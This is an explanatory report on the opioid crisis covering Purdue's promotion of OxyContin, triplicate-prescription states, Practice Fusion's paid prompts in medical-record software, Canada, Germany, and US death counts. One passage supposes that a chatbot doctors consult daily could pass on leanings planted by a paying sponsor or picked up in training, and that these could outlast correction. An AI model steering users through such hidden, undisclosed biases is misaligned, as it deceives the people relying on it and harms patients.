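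In 1996, the American Pain Society and the American Academy of Pain Medicine, two specialist societies, agreed on a joint statement about opioids for chronic pain, which appeared in print the following year. According to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*, the statement argued that opioids should have a role in treating chronic non-cancer pain, even as a first choice. Many states then passed "intractable pain acts", which removed penalties for prescribing opioids at high doses or for long periods, so doctors who feared losing their licences had less reason to hold back.

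The American Pain Society also campaigned for doctors to treat pain as the "fifth vital sign", checking it as routinely as pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. GAO dates the campaign to 1995, while *Pills and the damage done* dates it to 1996. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, made pain screening mandatory. In 2001 the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, introduced standards requiring hospitals to assess and treat pain.

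Asking patients about pain often helps, but once a nurse has recorded a 7 out of 10, the doctor has to respond, and a prescription is the quickest response. *Management of pain in the cancer patient* points out that the 2001 standards tied quality of care and patient satisfaction to pain control. It also attributes increased prescribing partly to cuts in payment for treatment by teams of different specialists, which left doctors with fewer alternatives to pills.

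Drug companies supported much of this work. Purdue funded more than 20,000 educational programmes on pain between 1996 and mid-2002, some of which earned doctors training credits they needed. It was one of 28 corporate donors listed on the American Pain Society's website, and it helped fund the websites of the American Academy of Pain Medicine and a patient group, the American Chronic Pain Association. Purdue was also one of only two drug companies that funded the Joint Commission's teaching on pain management, and the only company the commission allowed to distribute certain videos and a book on the subject. GAO thought this might have helped Purdue's representatives get into hospitals.

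Purdue was not the only company involved. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* examines a coalition linked to Janssen and the marketing of opioids to veterans.

This sponsorship probably gave doctors who already favoured wider use of opioids a much larger audience than their sceptical colleagues had. It doesn't prove that the companies bought the specialists' opinions. Portenoy and Foley had argued for wider use in 1986, a decade before OxyContin went on sale.

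Researchers disagree about how much the professional fifth-vital-sign campaign contributed to the rise in prescribing. *Management of pain in the cancer patient* describes the Joint Commission's standards as one of the causes of a "skyrocketing increase" in prescribing. *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain* implies that the campaign can't account for the rise alone, given how aggressively companies promoted extended-release oxycodone.

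The dates support the second view for OxyContin. Its prescriptions reached 5.9 million in 2000, the year before the standards took effect, and their growth then slowed to 21% in 2001 and less than 1% in 2002. The standards may still have helped to keep overall opioid prescribing rising until 2012. This effect is hard to measure because the standards reached hospitals across the country at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group.

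### States where Purdue expected to sell little

Promotion of OxyContin differed from state to state, and Alpert and colleagues used this variation to produce the best causal estimate so far of its effects. When OxyContin went on sale, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had triplicate prescription programmes, which required doctors to use a special form with three copies to prescribe strong opioids such as oxycodone. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that watched for irregular prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. In 2001, about 42% of California's doctors hadn't requested the forms, so they couldn't prescribe these drugs.

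Purdue learned from focus groups in 1995, before OxyContin's launch, that doctors in triplicate states would rarely use the drug. The resulting report recommended promoting it only to doctors elsewhere. Alpert and colleagues obtained these documents through public records requests. They then compared the five triplicate states with the rest of the country before and after 1996, an approach called difference-in-differences. If two groups of states follow similar trends until one gets much more exposure to a product, the gap that then opens between them is an estimate of the product's effect.

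By 2000, distributors were supplying about two and a half times as much OxyContin per person in the other states as in the triplicate states. The gap was still large in 2016, and overdose deaths grew faster in the states with more OxyContin.

Alpert and colleagues offer evidence that doctors in the five triplicate states weren't simply more cautious about opioids. The triplicate states and the other states used almost identical amounts per person of hydrocodone, a similar opioid whose common products the triplicate rules didn't cover. This is reassuring but isn't conclusive, because doctors who wanted to avoid the forms may have prescribed hydrocodone instead. OxyContin also spread much faster in the five other states that had prescribed the least oxycodone before 1996 than it did in the triplicate states.

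The paper's best evidence comes from Indiana and Michigan, which ended their triplicate programmes in 1994. A year later, doctors there were still prescribing oxycodone at rates close to those in the five triplicate states. But neither state required the forms when OxyContin arrived, and both took it up far more than the triplicate states did, so a cautious prescribing culture left over from the forms evidently didn't protect them.

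The study also helps explain how a drug with such a small share of prescriptions could affect the whole market. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, prescriptions for other oxycodone products followed the same path in both groups of states until 1996, then rose in the states where Purdue promoted OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues attribute the rise to marketing that made strong opioids in general seem a normal treatment for chronic pain.

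All five states had dropped their triplicate programmes by 2004, yet their OxyContin use stayed low. A plausible reason is that Purdue tended to visit the heaviest prescribers, who were by then mostly in other states. Between 2013 and 2016, doctors in those states received 44% to 71% more per resident in OxyContin-related payments, such as meals and travel. Doctors in triplicate states who first considered OxyContin in the 2000s may also have been harder to persuade, because by then reports of abuse had appeared and the FDA had removed the claim about lower abuse liability from the label.

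Nobody has data on how much Purdue spent in each state in the launch years, so the study's claim that Purdue promoted less in triplicate states rests on the company's plans and on payments recorded many years later. Some of these states also still required the forms in 2000, so the forms must account for part of the early difference. Powell (2025), in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, adds that triplicate status was probably not the only reason promotion varied by place. Purdue also targeted heavy opioid prescribers, and data on that targeting are hard to get. The triplicate study is therefore good evidence that OxyContin's launch and promotion together raised prescribing a great deal, but weaker evidence of how much the sales visits raised it by themselves. It also can't measure the effect of the consensus statement or the fifth-vital-sign campaign, because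 they reached doctors in both groups of states.

### Prompts inside the medical records

By 2016 US opioid prescribing had been falling for four years, and Purdue was looking for ways to reach doctors who had become wary. It agreed to pay about $1 million to Practice Fusion, a company that made software for keeping patients' medical records. In July 2016 Practice Fusion added prompts to the software that were designed to increase sales of Purdue's extended-release opioids. The prompts ran until spring 2019. Purdue's name didn't appear on them, and doctors had no way of knowing that a drug company had paid for them.

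*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) describes how Practice Fusion's prompts worked, using the statement of facts from the criminal case against the company. The software first asked the doctor to record a pain score, then showed a questionnaire about the pain. If the patient scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the doctor saw a menu of treatments. The menu included opioid therapy whatever the patient's condition, and it offered extended-release opioids even for pain that was less than severe, against the warnings on their labels. Practice Fusion took the other options from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which would have made the list look like ordinary guidance. The prompts appeared more than 230 million times.

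Li and Zhou compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the prompts existed with about 52,000 doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other systems. They counted prescriptions under Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. While the prompts were running, from 2016 to 2018, Practice Fusion's users made an estimated 5.9% more extended-release prescriptions than they otherwise would have, or about 0.8 more per doctor per year. Their prescribing of short-acting opioids, which the prompts didn't promote, didn't change significantly.

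After the prompts had gone, from 2019 to 2021, the difference was 11.6%. Both percentages are the same in an earlier version of the study, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Distort Human Capital?*. Prescribing was falling everywhere, so "more" here means that it fell less, as the averages in the November 2025 version show:

| Period | Extended-release prescriptions per Practice Fusion doctor per year | Per comparison doctor |
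|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 (before the prompts) | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018 (prompts running) | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021 (after removal) | 9.5 | 8.7 |

The average effect was larger after the prompts stopped because the effect had built up gradually between 2016 and 2018 and then levelled off. The average for the earlier period therefore includes months when the prompts had hardly begun to work.

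Li and Zhou think the prompts changed doctors' habits. The November 2025 version of their paper reports that these doctors were prescribing to more patients, while the amount per patient stayed the same. Doctors who moved to a new place or employer after 2018, and so saw new patients, showed an effect of similar size. Both findings count against the alternative explanation that the prompts had made some patients dependent, and those patients kept asking for refills.

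A more serious worry is that Practice Fusion's users prescribed less to begin with. If tighter opioid rules made the heavier prescribers in the comparison group cut back more, the gap would have narrowed even without the software's prompts. The two groups followed similar trends before 2015, which counts against this explanation, though the data go back only to 2013. It also wouldn't explain why Practice Fusion's users ended up prescribing more than the comparison group.

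The April 2024 version puts the extra cost to Medicare at about $2.5 million a year while the prompts ran and $5.0 million a year afterwards, while the November 2025 version gives about $2 million a year for the period of the prompts. These sums are small compared with OxyContin's sales, and the episode came too late to have caused the rise in US prescribing and could at most have slowed the decline.

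In the April 2024 version, Li and Zhou also studied doctors who had openly accepted meals or other benefits from Purdue. After Purdue stopped these payments in 2019, the doctors prescribed fewer extended-release opioids than the comparison group. Li and Zhou infer that hidden influence lasts longer because people don't discount advice they believe is neutral. That is plausible, but by then doctors with a public record of taking Purdue's money also had a reason to distance themselves from the company. The November 2025 version offers better evidence. The lasting effect was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement with Practice Fusion got more public attention, while state limits on opioid prescribing didn't reduce it.

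Practice Fusion's prompts followed fixed rules and were much simpler than a modern AI model, although the 2024 version calls them AI. Any lesson for chatbots is therefore an inference. But a doctor who consults a chatbot about treatment every day could pick up its leanings in the same way, whether a sponsor paid for them or they arose by accident in training. The doctor might keep those leanings after the company corrected the model.

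## What happened in Canada, and why some countries differed

Canada lacked several things that people often blame for the US opioid crisis. Public insurance pays for doctors and hospitals, and provincial plans pay for many older and poorer people's medicines. The US hospital standards on pain didn't apply there. Opioid makers may advertise to health professionals but not to the public, according to *Canada intends to further restrict promotion* from RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation.

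Yet Canadians became the world's second-heaviest users of prescription opioids. *Trends and changes in prescription opioid analgesic dispensing in Canada 2005–2012* puts consumption in 2009–11 at 28,731 standard daily doses per million people, compared with 51,081 in the United States. Opioid-related deaths also rose. *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America* (Fischer, Pang and Jones, 2020) reports 4,614 in Canada in 2018 and 47,590 in the United States, which works out to roughly 12 and 15 per 100,000 people.

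### The Canadian label and the Toronto pain course

When Health Canada approved OxyContin in 1996, it accepted wording at least as misleading as the FDA's. *Opioid promotion in Canada* (Lexchin, 2024) quotes the product monograph, the Canadian equivalent of a US label: "Drug abuse is not a problem in patients with pain" for whom the drug is appropriate. The claim apparently came from a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, presumably Porter and Jick's. The monograph set no maximum dose, and Health Canada didn't require a statement about the risk of addiction, although five of the 24 studies cited in Purdue's submission discussed how addictive opioids can be.

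Canadian companies may promote a drug only with material from its monograph. Purdue's monograph said that abuse was not a problem, so the company could repeat this to doctors with the regulator's approval. The FDA strengthened the US label in 2001. Health Canada knew about this but did not act until 2006, when it added a warning against crushing the tablets and changed the sentence to say that abuse is "usually" not a problem. Health Canada's weak legal powers don't fully explain the delay, because until 2007 the FDA also had to negotiate label changes with companies.

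Drug companies also helped pay for medical teaching. In 1993 Purdue sponsored a Toronto workshop at which Russell Portenoy, co-author of the 38-patient series, said that pain patients' risk of addiction was probably very low. Between 2002 and 2006, Purdue and three other companies gave CAN$117,000 towards a week-long pain course for health students at the University of Toronto. Until 2010 students could get a book, produced by Purdue, that listed oxycodone as a weak opioid, although oxycodone is at least one and a half times as potent as morphine. A guest lecturer who belonged to Purdue's speakers' bureau showed a slide that quoted a medical journal article as saying that trials gave "strong" and "consistent" evidence for opioids in chronic pain. The article contained no such sentence, and the lecturer later called the slide an inadvertent error.

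Global News' *Patient safety may have been put at risk* reports that the university contacted almost 1,400 former medical students and told them to disregard the material on oxycodone after a former student, Navindra Persaud, raised concerns. Nobody has shown that the course changed how the students prescribed. Canada has no public database of company payments to doctors, so researchers can't repeat the US studies that link such payments to prescribing. Lexchin thinks it highly unlikely that promotion works differently on Canadian doctors, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

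### Ontario before and after the public plan paid

In January 2000 Ontario, the most populous province, added OxyContin to the list of drugs its public plan pays for. The plan covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people, mainly those on low incomes. In 2009 Irfan Dhalla and colleagues published a study of prescribing and deaths before and after that date. They read coroners' files on 7,099 deaths involving drugs or alcohol between 1991 and 2004, and found that opioids were a cause of 3,406 of them.

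Opioid prescriptions in Ontario rose by only 29% between 1991 and 2007, from 458 to 591 per 1,000 people a year. Oxycodone prescriptions rose more than eightfold, from 23 to 197 per 1,000, while codeine prescriptions gradually declined. Oxycodone prescriptions increased by 174 per 1,000 and all opioid prescriptions by only 133, so doctors must have been partly replacing weaker drugs with a stronger one.

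| Deaths per million people in Ontario | 1991 | 1999 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any opioid | 13.7 | 19.4 | 27.2 |
| Oxycodone | not given | 1.39 | 7.17 |

Dhalla and colleagues used a statistical model to test whether the two death rates rose faster after the listing, and both did. Accidental deaths made up most of the rise, and suicides did not increase significantly.

The evidence that the listing increased deaths is weaker than the fivefold rise in oxycodone deaths suggests. Opioid deaths rose by about 40% in the eight years before the listing and by about 40% again in the five years after it, so the yearly increase roughly doubled. OxyContin had been on sale in Canada since 1996 to anyone who could pay or had private insurance, and Dhalla and colleagues had no comparison province. If Purdue's promotion or the illegal market also changed around 2000, the model's estimate for the listing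 would include the effect of that change. The median age of the people who died was 40, well below the age at which the plan covers everyone. The listing could still have affected them through coverage for people on low incomes, through pills that patients passed on or sold, or by making doctors more comfortable with the drug.

The study gives better evidence that prescriptions were involved in many of the deaths. Dhalla and colleagues had individual prescription records for 1,095 of the people who died, and 56% of these people had filled an opioid prescription in the month before death. Of 75 people who received oxycodone after their last visit to a doctor, 50 had it in their bodies when they died. But about 92% of oxycodone deaths also involved another drug that slows the nervous system, such as alcohol or a tranquilliser.

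Health Canada's approval and monograph applied in Quebec too, but doctors and pharmacies there supplied far less opioid per person, in some comparisons a third as much as in other provinces. Fischer and colleagues point out that Quebec avoided the dramatic rise in deaths. Quebec differs from the rest of Canada in many other ways, and they concede that some places don't fit the pattern. Washington and Oregon had high prescribing and are close to British Columbia, where fentanyl was killing many people, yet deaths from synthetic opioids had barely risen in either state. Still, Quebec's experience suggests that a misleading label did much less damage where doctors prescribed less.

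### Restrictions after 2010

A national guideline in 2010 advised doctors to take particular care above the equivalent of 200 mg of morphine a day. *High-Dose Opioid Prescribing and Opioid-Related Hospitalization* examines what followed among people eligible for Ontario's public plan. The proportion using opioids fell from 27% in the first half of 2010 to 23% in the second half of 2014. But by the end of 2014, 41% of patients on long-acting opioids were taking more than 200 mg a day, and high doses had become more common among those who stayed on treatment. Part of this increase could be due to patients on low doses stopping, which would make high doses more common among the rest even if nobody took more.

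In 2012 Purdue replaced OxyContin in Canada with OxyNeo, the version that was harder to crush. Ontario's plan began requiring doctors to get approval before it would pay for long-acting oxycodone, and the number of people using the drug through the plan fell from 11,492 to 3,832 in a year. Nationally, oxycodone dispensing fell by 46% after OxyNeo arrived, but dispensing of hydromorphone, another strong opioid, rose by 48%. The total amount of long-acting opioids dispensed per person fell by only 15% between February 2012 and April 2016. The stricter 2017 guideline recommended keeping patients who were starting opioids for chronic pain below 90 mg of morphine a day.

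Canada passed Vanessa's Law in 2014, eighteen years after OxyContin's approval and two years after its withdrawal there. The law is named after Vanessa Young, a teenager who died in 2000 while taking a stomach drug, so opioids weren't its original target. According to Health Canada's *Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act (Vanessa's Law)*, its powers over recalls and labels took effect immediately, as did its injunctions and heavier penalties. The Act also provided for hospitals to report serious drug reactions.

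Purdue was still promoting opioids in 2015, when it spent more than CAN$4 million on marketing a single patch, Butrans, according to Lexchin. In May 2018, new regulations let the health minister require opioid makers to have a plan for managing their drugs' risks, including advance review of the material they gave to health professionals. The following month, Health Canada's *Notice of Intent to Restrict the Marketing and Advertising of Opioids* proposed going further. In the Maclean's article *Health Canada plans to severely restrict opioid marketing as death toll mounts*, Persaud complained that the department was consulting the drug industry, among others, and had failed to monitor the safety of long-acting opioids after approving them.

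Health Canada (2019) proposed that companies use only approved statements in promotion, word for word and with risks and benefits balanced. This would stop sales representatives from exaggerating, but it wouldn't have stopped Purdue in 1996, when the approved statement was itself misleading.

Restrictions on prescribing came too late to end the deaths, and illegally made fentanyl now accounts for many of them. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Statement from the Council of Chief Medical Officers of Health* (2026) reports 5,608 opioid-related deaths in 2025, 23% fewer than in 2024.

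### High consumption and few deaths in Germany

Germany is the usual example of a country that uses a lot of prescription opioids without a crisis. *Opioid prescription patterns in Germany and the global opioid epidemic* (Rosner, Neicun and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 United Nations report that puts German consumption at 28,842 daily doses per million people. That is almost exactly Canada's level in 2009–11. But Germany had 2,150 deaths from all drugs in 2025, according to DW's *Germany reports 'shock' rise in drug deaths among under-30s* (2026). Canada, with about half Germany's population, had more than twice as many deaths from opioids alone.

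It is less clear that Germans ever consumed more opioids than Americans. Pierce, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2021), in *Is Europe facing an opioid crisis like the United States?*, put Germany ahead by 2016–18, with 21,667 daily doses per million. That would require US consumption to have fallen by more than half in about seven years, much faster than US prescription counts fell. *Rate of opioid use disorder in adults* cites other data that put US consumption still about a third higher in 2016. Pierce and colleagues also doubt the quality of the international consumption figures.

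The national total also doesn't show who takes the drugs. In *Opioidverordnungen bei Versicherten ohne Krebserkrankung in Deutschland*, Lappe, Grandt and colleagues (2024) analysed the records of 6.8 million adults without cancer covered by one large health insurer. In 2021, 5.7% of them received an opioid and 1.9% received long-term treatment. In the US survey of 2011–12, about 6.9% of adults had taken one in the past month alone. Germans mostly received tilidine and tramadol, which are weaker than morphine, and only 0.6% received oxycodone. Of the long-term patients whose records went back five years, 70% were 65 or older. AI companies' user counts have the same limitation as national totals, since they don't show how many people use a chatbot for hours every day.

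Pierce and colleagues offer several reasons why most of Europe avoided a US-style crisis. One is that European countries ban advertising drugs to patients, but Canada bans such advertising for opioids and still had a crisis. Another is that illegally made fentanyl hardly reached Europe outside Estonia. That helps explain the difference in recent deaths, but Ontario's opioid deaths had doubled by 2004, well before illegal fentanyl spread in Canada.

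Their other two explanations are more plausible. In Europe, fewer prescribed pills reach the street and fewer patients collect prescriptions from several doctors. Germany's rules may contribute to this. *Prescription of Opioid Analgesics for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain in Germany despite Contraindications* explains that doctors must prescribe most opioids on special forms from a federal agency, which monitors the supply chain. Tramadol and the common form of tilidine, which are weaker opioids, are exempt, so doctors have a practical reason to choose them. OxyContin's slow uptake in the US triplicate states makes this explanation more credible. The German government has also argued that hospitals' pay didn't depend on making patients pain-free, and that doctors had no financial incentive to prescribe opioids.

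Finally, free addiction treatment is easier to get in most of Europe than in the United States. This could reduce deaths even if many patients became addicted, as may have happened in Germany. *Critical discussion of new data regarding prevalence of opioid use disorder* discusses two German studies that found high rates of opioid use disorder among patients with chronic pain. It contrasts these rates with annual drug deaths of 1.6 per 100,000 people in Germany and 20 per 100,000 in the United States, but warns that countries record deaths differently.

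The evidence that Germany has no opioid epidemic is weaker than specialists' confident agreement suggests. Rosner and colleagues rated eight of the twelve prescribing studies they reviewed as weak, and Germany has no national monitoring of opioid use. Schneider (2026) attributes 184 deaths in 2023 to opioid medicines, compared with 712 linked to heroin. Deaths linked to tranquillisers, opioid painkillers and other psychoactive medicines rose from 365 in 2021 to 769 in 2025, though other drugs usually contributed.

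Opioids other than prescription painkillers can also cause a high death rate. Scotland had 22.7 opioid deaths per 100,000 people in 2018, a higher rate than the United States, and the main drugs involved were heroin and methadone.

### Which causes were necessary

Canada had a prescription opioid crisis without private medical insurance, advertising to patients or the US hospital standards on pain, so these weren't necessary for one, though they may well have made the US crisis worse. Around the peak, US consumption was nearly twice Canada's. Cornell and Romero found in *Consumption of Prescription Opioids for Pain* that US clinicians prescribed opioids more often, at higher doses and at more stages of treatment than clinicians elsewhere.

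Promotion to doctors is harder to classify because Purdue did it in both Canada and the US, so comparing the two countries can't show what would have happened without it. Evidence from the US triplicate states suggests that promotion made the crisis larger, but not that the crisis depended on it.

Harm of this kind does seem to require that doctors give strong opioids to a large part of the population to take at home, with few checks on who receives them and for how long. The United States and most of Canada met that condition. Opioid prescribing was much lower in Quebec, and Germany gave most patients weaker drugs and controlled the stronger ones more tightly. *Non-medical use of prescription opioids and prescription opioid-related harms* (2014) gives a similar explanation for why North America fared so badly, but describes the causal evidence as limited. It is still limited, because the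 argument depends on a few places that differ in many other ways.

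## How the harm was detected and how much of it prescribing caused

By 2000, four years after OxyContin's launch, reports of widespread abuse had appeared. Officials began to act in 2001. West Virginia sued Purdue in June, the FDA strengthened the label's warnings, and Florida's attorney general began investigating the company's marketing in November.

The first measures were weak. Florida closed its investigation after about a year, and Purdue paid the state $2 million. OxyContin's new label had a stronger warning, but according to Alpert and colleagues it also expanded the drug's market for chronic use. OxyContin's annual revenue rose from $1.1 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2010, even though Purdue paid more than $600 million in fines in 2007 for misleading advertising. Total US opioid prescribing kept rising until 2012.

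### Early warning signs

Local doctors and coroners saw the harm before any national agency did, but each saw only a small part of it. A doctor in a small town might have several patients addicted to OxyContin within a few months and still not know whether the town was unusual. GAO's 2003 report traces the early accounts to a handful of states, including Maine, Kentucky and West Virginia, so it was reasonable at first to think the abuse was a local problem. A coroner could find oxycodone in a body, but the test didn't show which company had made the pill or whether the person had a prescription for it.

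The FDA also gets reports of side effects from companies, doctors and patients. Doctors don't have to send them, and they have most reason to report an unexpected effect in their own patient. Overdose is a known risk of every opioid, so they have less reason to report one. If the victim got the pills from a neighbour, the prescribing doctor may never have heard about the death.

Poison centres mostly count calls from people who want advice about someone still alive. Addiction clinics often see patients only after years of use, and the number they admit depends on how many places they have as well as on need.

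None of these sources counted how many people were taking the drug. If calls about oxycodone double in a state where prescriptions have also doubled, more people are being harmed, but a manufacturer can truthfully say that the risk per prescription hasn't changed. GAO said in 2003 that it couldn't assess whether OxyContin's growing availability had increased abuse, because the data on abuse were unreliable, incomplete and late.

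### What the official statistics left out

US statisticians assign standard codes to each death certificate. CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts* explains that a single code covers oxycodone, hydrocodone, morphine and codeine, so nobody can count OxyContin deaths from the codes. Another code covers both fentanyl and tramadol. The codes used before 1999 didn't identify types of opioid in a way that researchers can reliably link to later years. This is probably one reason official accounts of prescription opioid deaths tend to start in 1999, three years after OxyContin's launch.

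Many overdose death certificates didn't name a drug. CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026) reports that the share of overdose deaths with a specific drug recorded rose from 81% in 2014 to 96% in 2024. Better recording on that scale could raise the official count of deaths from a drug by nearly a fifth even if the drug killed no more people than before. Alpert and colleagues mostly studied deaths from all drugs together to avoid this problem.

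Overdose deaths also take longer to reach the national figures, because coroners often wait for toxicology tests. The Buehler Center for Health Policy and Economics at Northwestern University puts the delay at about four months, compared with two weeks for deaths from cancer or heart disease. Detailed analysis used to take much longer. CDC did not publish its report on prescription painkiller deaths between 1999 and 2008 until November 2011.

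Information on use was no better. Federal records show how much oxycodone distributors shipped to each state, but not how many people took it, and the public version doesn't separate OxyContin from other brands. The national survey of drug use has figures for OxyContin misuse only from 2004 onward, eight years after the drug went on sale.

That survey defines misuse as taking a medicine that "was not prescribed for you" or taking it only for the feeling it causes. The first part matters because much of the harm fell on people other than the patients. A trial could measure addiction perfectly in every participant and still miss a patient's teenage son who took pills from the bathroom cabinet. Many of the people in the Ontario study of overdose deaths had no recent opioid prescription. Alpert and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Powell, Pacula and Taylor, which found that when Medicare made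 opioids easier to get, more of them reached people without prescriptions and overdose deaths rose.

Addiction among the patients themselves was easy to misread. A patient who runs out of pills early and asks for a higher dose may be addicted, or may be in pain because the dose is too small. Some pain specialists called the second case "pseudoaddiction" and treated it by prescribing more. A doctor who believed this could take symptoms of addiction as a sign that the patient needed more of the drug. Researchers haven't fully solved the problem, since the rate of opioid use disorder in the FDA-ordered studies differed fourfold between the two definitions for the same patients.

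### Deaths since 1999

According to the CDC, opioid overdoses killed about 806,000 people from 1999 to 2023, and deaths rose in three stages. Deaths from prescription opioids began to rise in about 1999, after a decade of growth in prescribing. Heroin deaths began to rise rapidly in 2010. From 2013, illegally made fentanyl, which is far more potent than heroin, caused a third and much larger increase.

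Earlier editions of the same count show that most of the deaths came late. CDC's *Understanding the Epidemic* gave a total of more than 350,000 deaths up to 2016, and CDC's *Understanding the Opioid Overdose Epidemic* gave more than 564,000 up to 2020. The middle rows below are the differences between successive totals. The last two rows come from CDC's *Drug Overdoses* and CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

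| Years | Opioid overdose deaths in the US |
|---|---|
| 1999–2016 (18 years) | about 350,000 |
| 2017–2020 (4 years) | about 214,000 |
| 2021–2023 (3 years) | about 242,000 |
| 2024 | 54,045 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 44,564 |

The total is about 905,000 deaths, roughly 60% of them after 2016, by which time prescribing had been falling for years. USAFacts' *Are fentanyl overdose deaths rising in the US?* reports that fentanyl deaths rose every year from 2013 to a record in 2022. In 2024, 47,735 deaths involved fentanyl or another synthetic opioid, 7,989 involved the group that includes oxycodone and morphine, and 2,743 involved heroin. A death that involved drugs from two of these categories is counted in both.

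Deaths involving prescription opioids peaked at 17,029 in 2017, according to Pain News Network's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Down Significantly*. Prescribing had peaked five years earlier. The count, which apparently includes methadone, covers deaths involving the kinds of opioid that doctors prescribe, whether or not a doctor had prescribed them to the person who died. Some of the people counted had also taken fentanyl.

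Overdose deaths from all drugs fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024 and to about 70,000 in 2025. The latest figure from CDC (2026) is 67,798 for the twelve months to March 2026, down 12.3% on the year before. The decline has slowed (*Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, 2026), and deaths began rising in several western states in late 2024. In the West, powdered fentanyl has been replacing counterfeit pills, which are generally weaker. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, counted 430 counties where deaths rose in the latest year and 842 where they fell. CDC attributes the national decline to wider access to naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), more addiction treatment and changes in the illegal supply, but hasn't worked out how much each contributed.

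Deaths kept rising for ten years after prescribing began to fall, so the recent decline in deaths is poor evidence that prescribing less saved lives. The earlier rise is not good evidence that prescribing was harmless either, because people already addicted could switch to illegal drugs.

### What "almost one million" includes

When the FDA ordered new warnings in 2025, its commissioner, Marty Makary, referred to "the death of almost one million Americans during the opioid epidemic". The announcement doesn't define that figure. By CDC's counts, about 860,000 people had died of opioid overdoses by the end of 2024. *The Opioid Epidemic in the United States*, by SHADAC, a health data centre at the University of Minnesota, reports more than one million deaths since 2000 from all drugs, including cocaine and methamphetamine. Makary may have been rounding up the opioid total or using an older total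 for all drugs.

In either case the figure includes people who died from heroin and illegal fentanyl, some of whom had never taken a prescription opioid. It also includes suicides, which made up 5.6% of overdose deaths in 2024. Quoting it as the number of people killed by opioid prescribing therefore overstates what the records can support.

### Prescriptions or despair

Some economists think people's circumstances contributed more to overdose deaths than the supply of pills did. In 2015 and 2017, Anne Case and Angus Deaton grouped overdoses with suicides and alcohol-related deaths as "deaths of despair" and suggested that worsening economic and cultural conditions had increased all three.

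The best evidence for this view comes from places hit by an economic shock. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found in 2020 that overdose and suicide deaths rose more in US counties more exposed to competition from Chinese imports. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues found in the same year that opioid deaths rose in manufacturing counties after nearby car plants closed. Prescribing alone can't easily explain these results. Christopher Ruhm also found that overdose deaths without opioids rose almost as fast between 1999 and 2016 as deaths involving opioids, and OxyContin isn't an obvious cause of deaths from cocaine or methamphetamine.

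But even if a plant closure increases overdoses in a county where opioids are plentiful, we don't know what it would have done in a county with few. In another study, Ruhm compared the two explanations and found that access to opioids, rather than economic conditions, was a major cause of the growth in overdose deaths after 1999.

Alpert and colleagues tested the despair explanation by comparing the five triplicate states, where special prescription forms had kept OxyContin use low, with the rest of the country. Before 1996 the triplicate states had the higher overdose death rate, partly because of cocaine, and the two groups followed similar trends. Within a few years of OxyContin's launch, the other states had the higher rate. If despair had caused this reversal, suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths should have diverged at the same time. Trends in both already differed between the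 two groups before 1996, and neither showed a similar change after the launch. Controlling for unemployment and local economic shocks did not change the result.

The estimates for the states without triplicate forms are as follows. The last column is simple arithmetic from the one before it.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year | Increase over the expected rate | Share of all overdose deaths |
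|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% | 24% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% | 40% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% | 43% |

States without triplicate programs would have had an average of 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had been triplicate states when OxyContin arrived. Until 2010, the gap in overdose deaths came from deaths involving the group of opioids that includes oxycodone. Heroin deaths rose faster in states without triplicate programs after Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush in 2010, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A gap in fentanyl deaths opened in 2014.

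Because there were only five triplicate states, Alpert and colleagues checked whether the pattern could be a coincidence. They looked at every other possible group of five states, and none had such slow growth in deaths in all three periods. Nearly every triplicate state also did better than its neighbours, and the result held when they compared only large cities.

The estimate for 2011–2017 is less certain than the one for the decade before. Fentanyl spread through the West later than through other regions, and according to the Buehler Center it grew rapidly there only after about 2018. Two of the triplicate states, California and Idaho, are in the West, so their location may explain some of their apparent protection. Alpert and colleagues got similar results when they allowed each region its own trend, which makes location less likely to explain much of the gap.

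Arteaga and Barone (2023) also found a strong causal link between where Purdue targeted its promotion and later increases in prescription opioids, and estimated that greater access to potent opioids dramatically increased deaths. Their study isn't fully independent support, because it too relies on Purdue records disclosed in lawsuits.

### A fair share for prescribing

Alpert and colleagues' largest estimate is that OxyContin explains 79% of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996. To reach it, they extrapolated to a country with no OxyContin at all, although every state had some. The 79% is a share of the rise in deaths, so it isn't directly comparable with the 34%, which is a share of all the deaths.

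The estimate for 2001–2010, about 40% of overdose deaths outside the triplicate states, is the best supported because it predates illegal fentanyl. It measures the deaths added by the launch and promotion of OxyContin, compared with the triplicate states, which had less of it. OxyContin and other prescribed opioids killed people in the triplicate states too, so prescribing as a whole probably caused a higher share. But four of the triplicate states are among the largest in the country, which lowers the national share. It seems fair to hold prescribing responsible for starting the epidemic and for roughly half of the opioid deaths up to 2017.

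There is no comparable estimate after 2017. Some people who died from fentanyl had started on prescribed pills, but death certificates don't record which ones.

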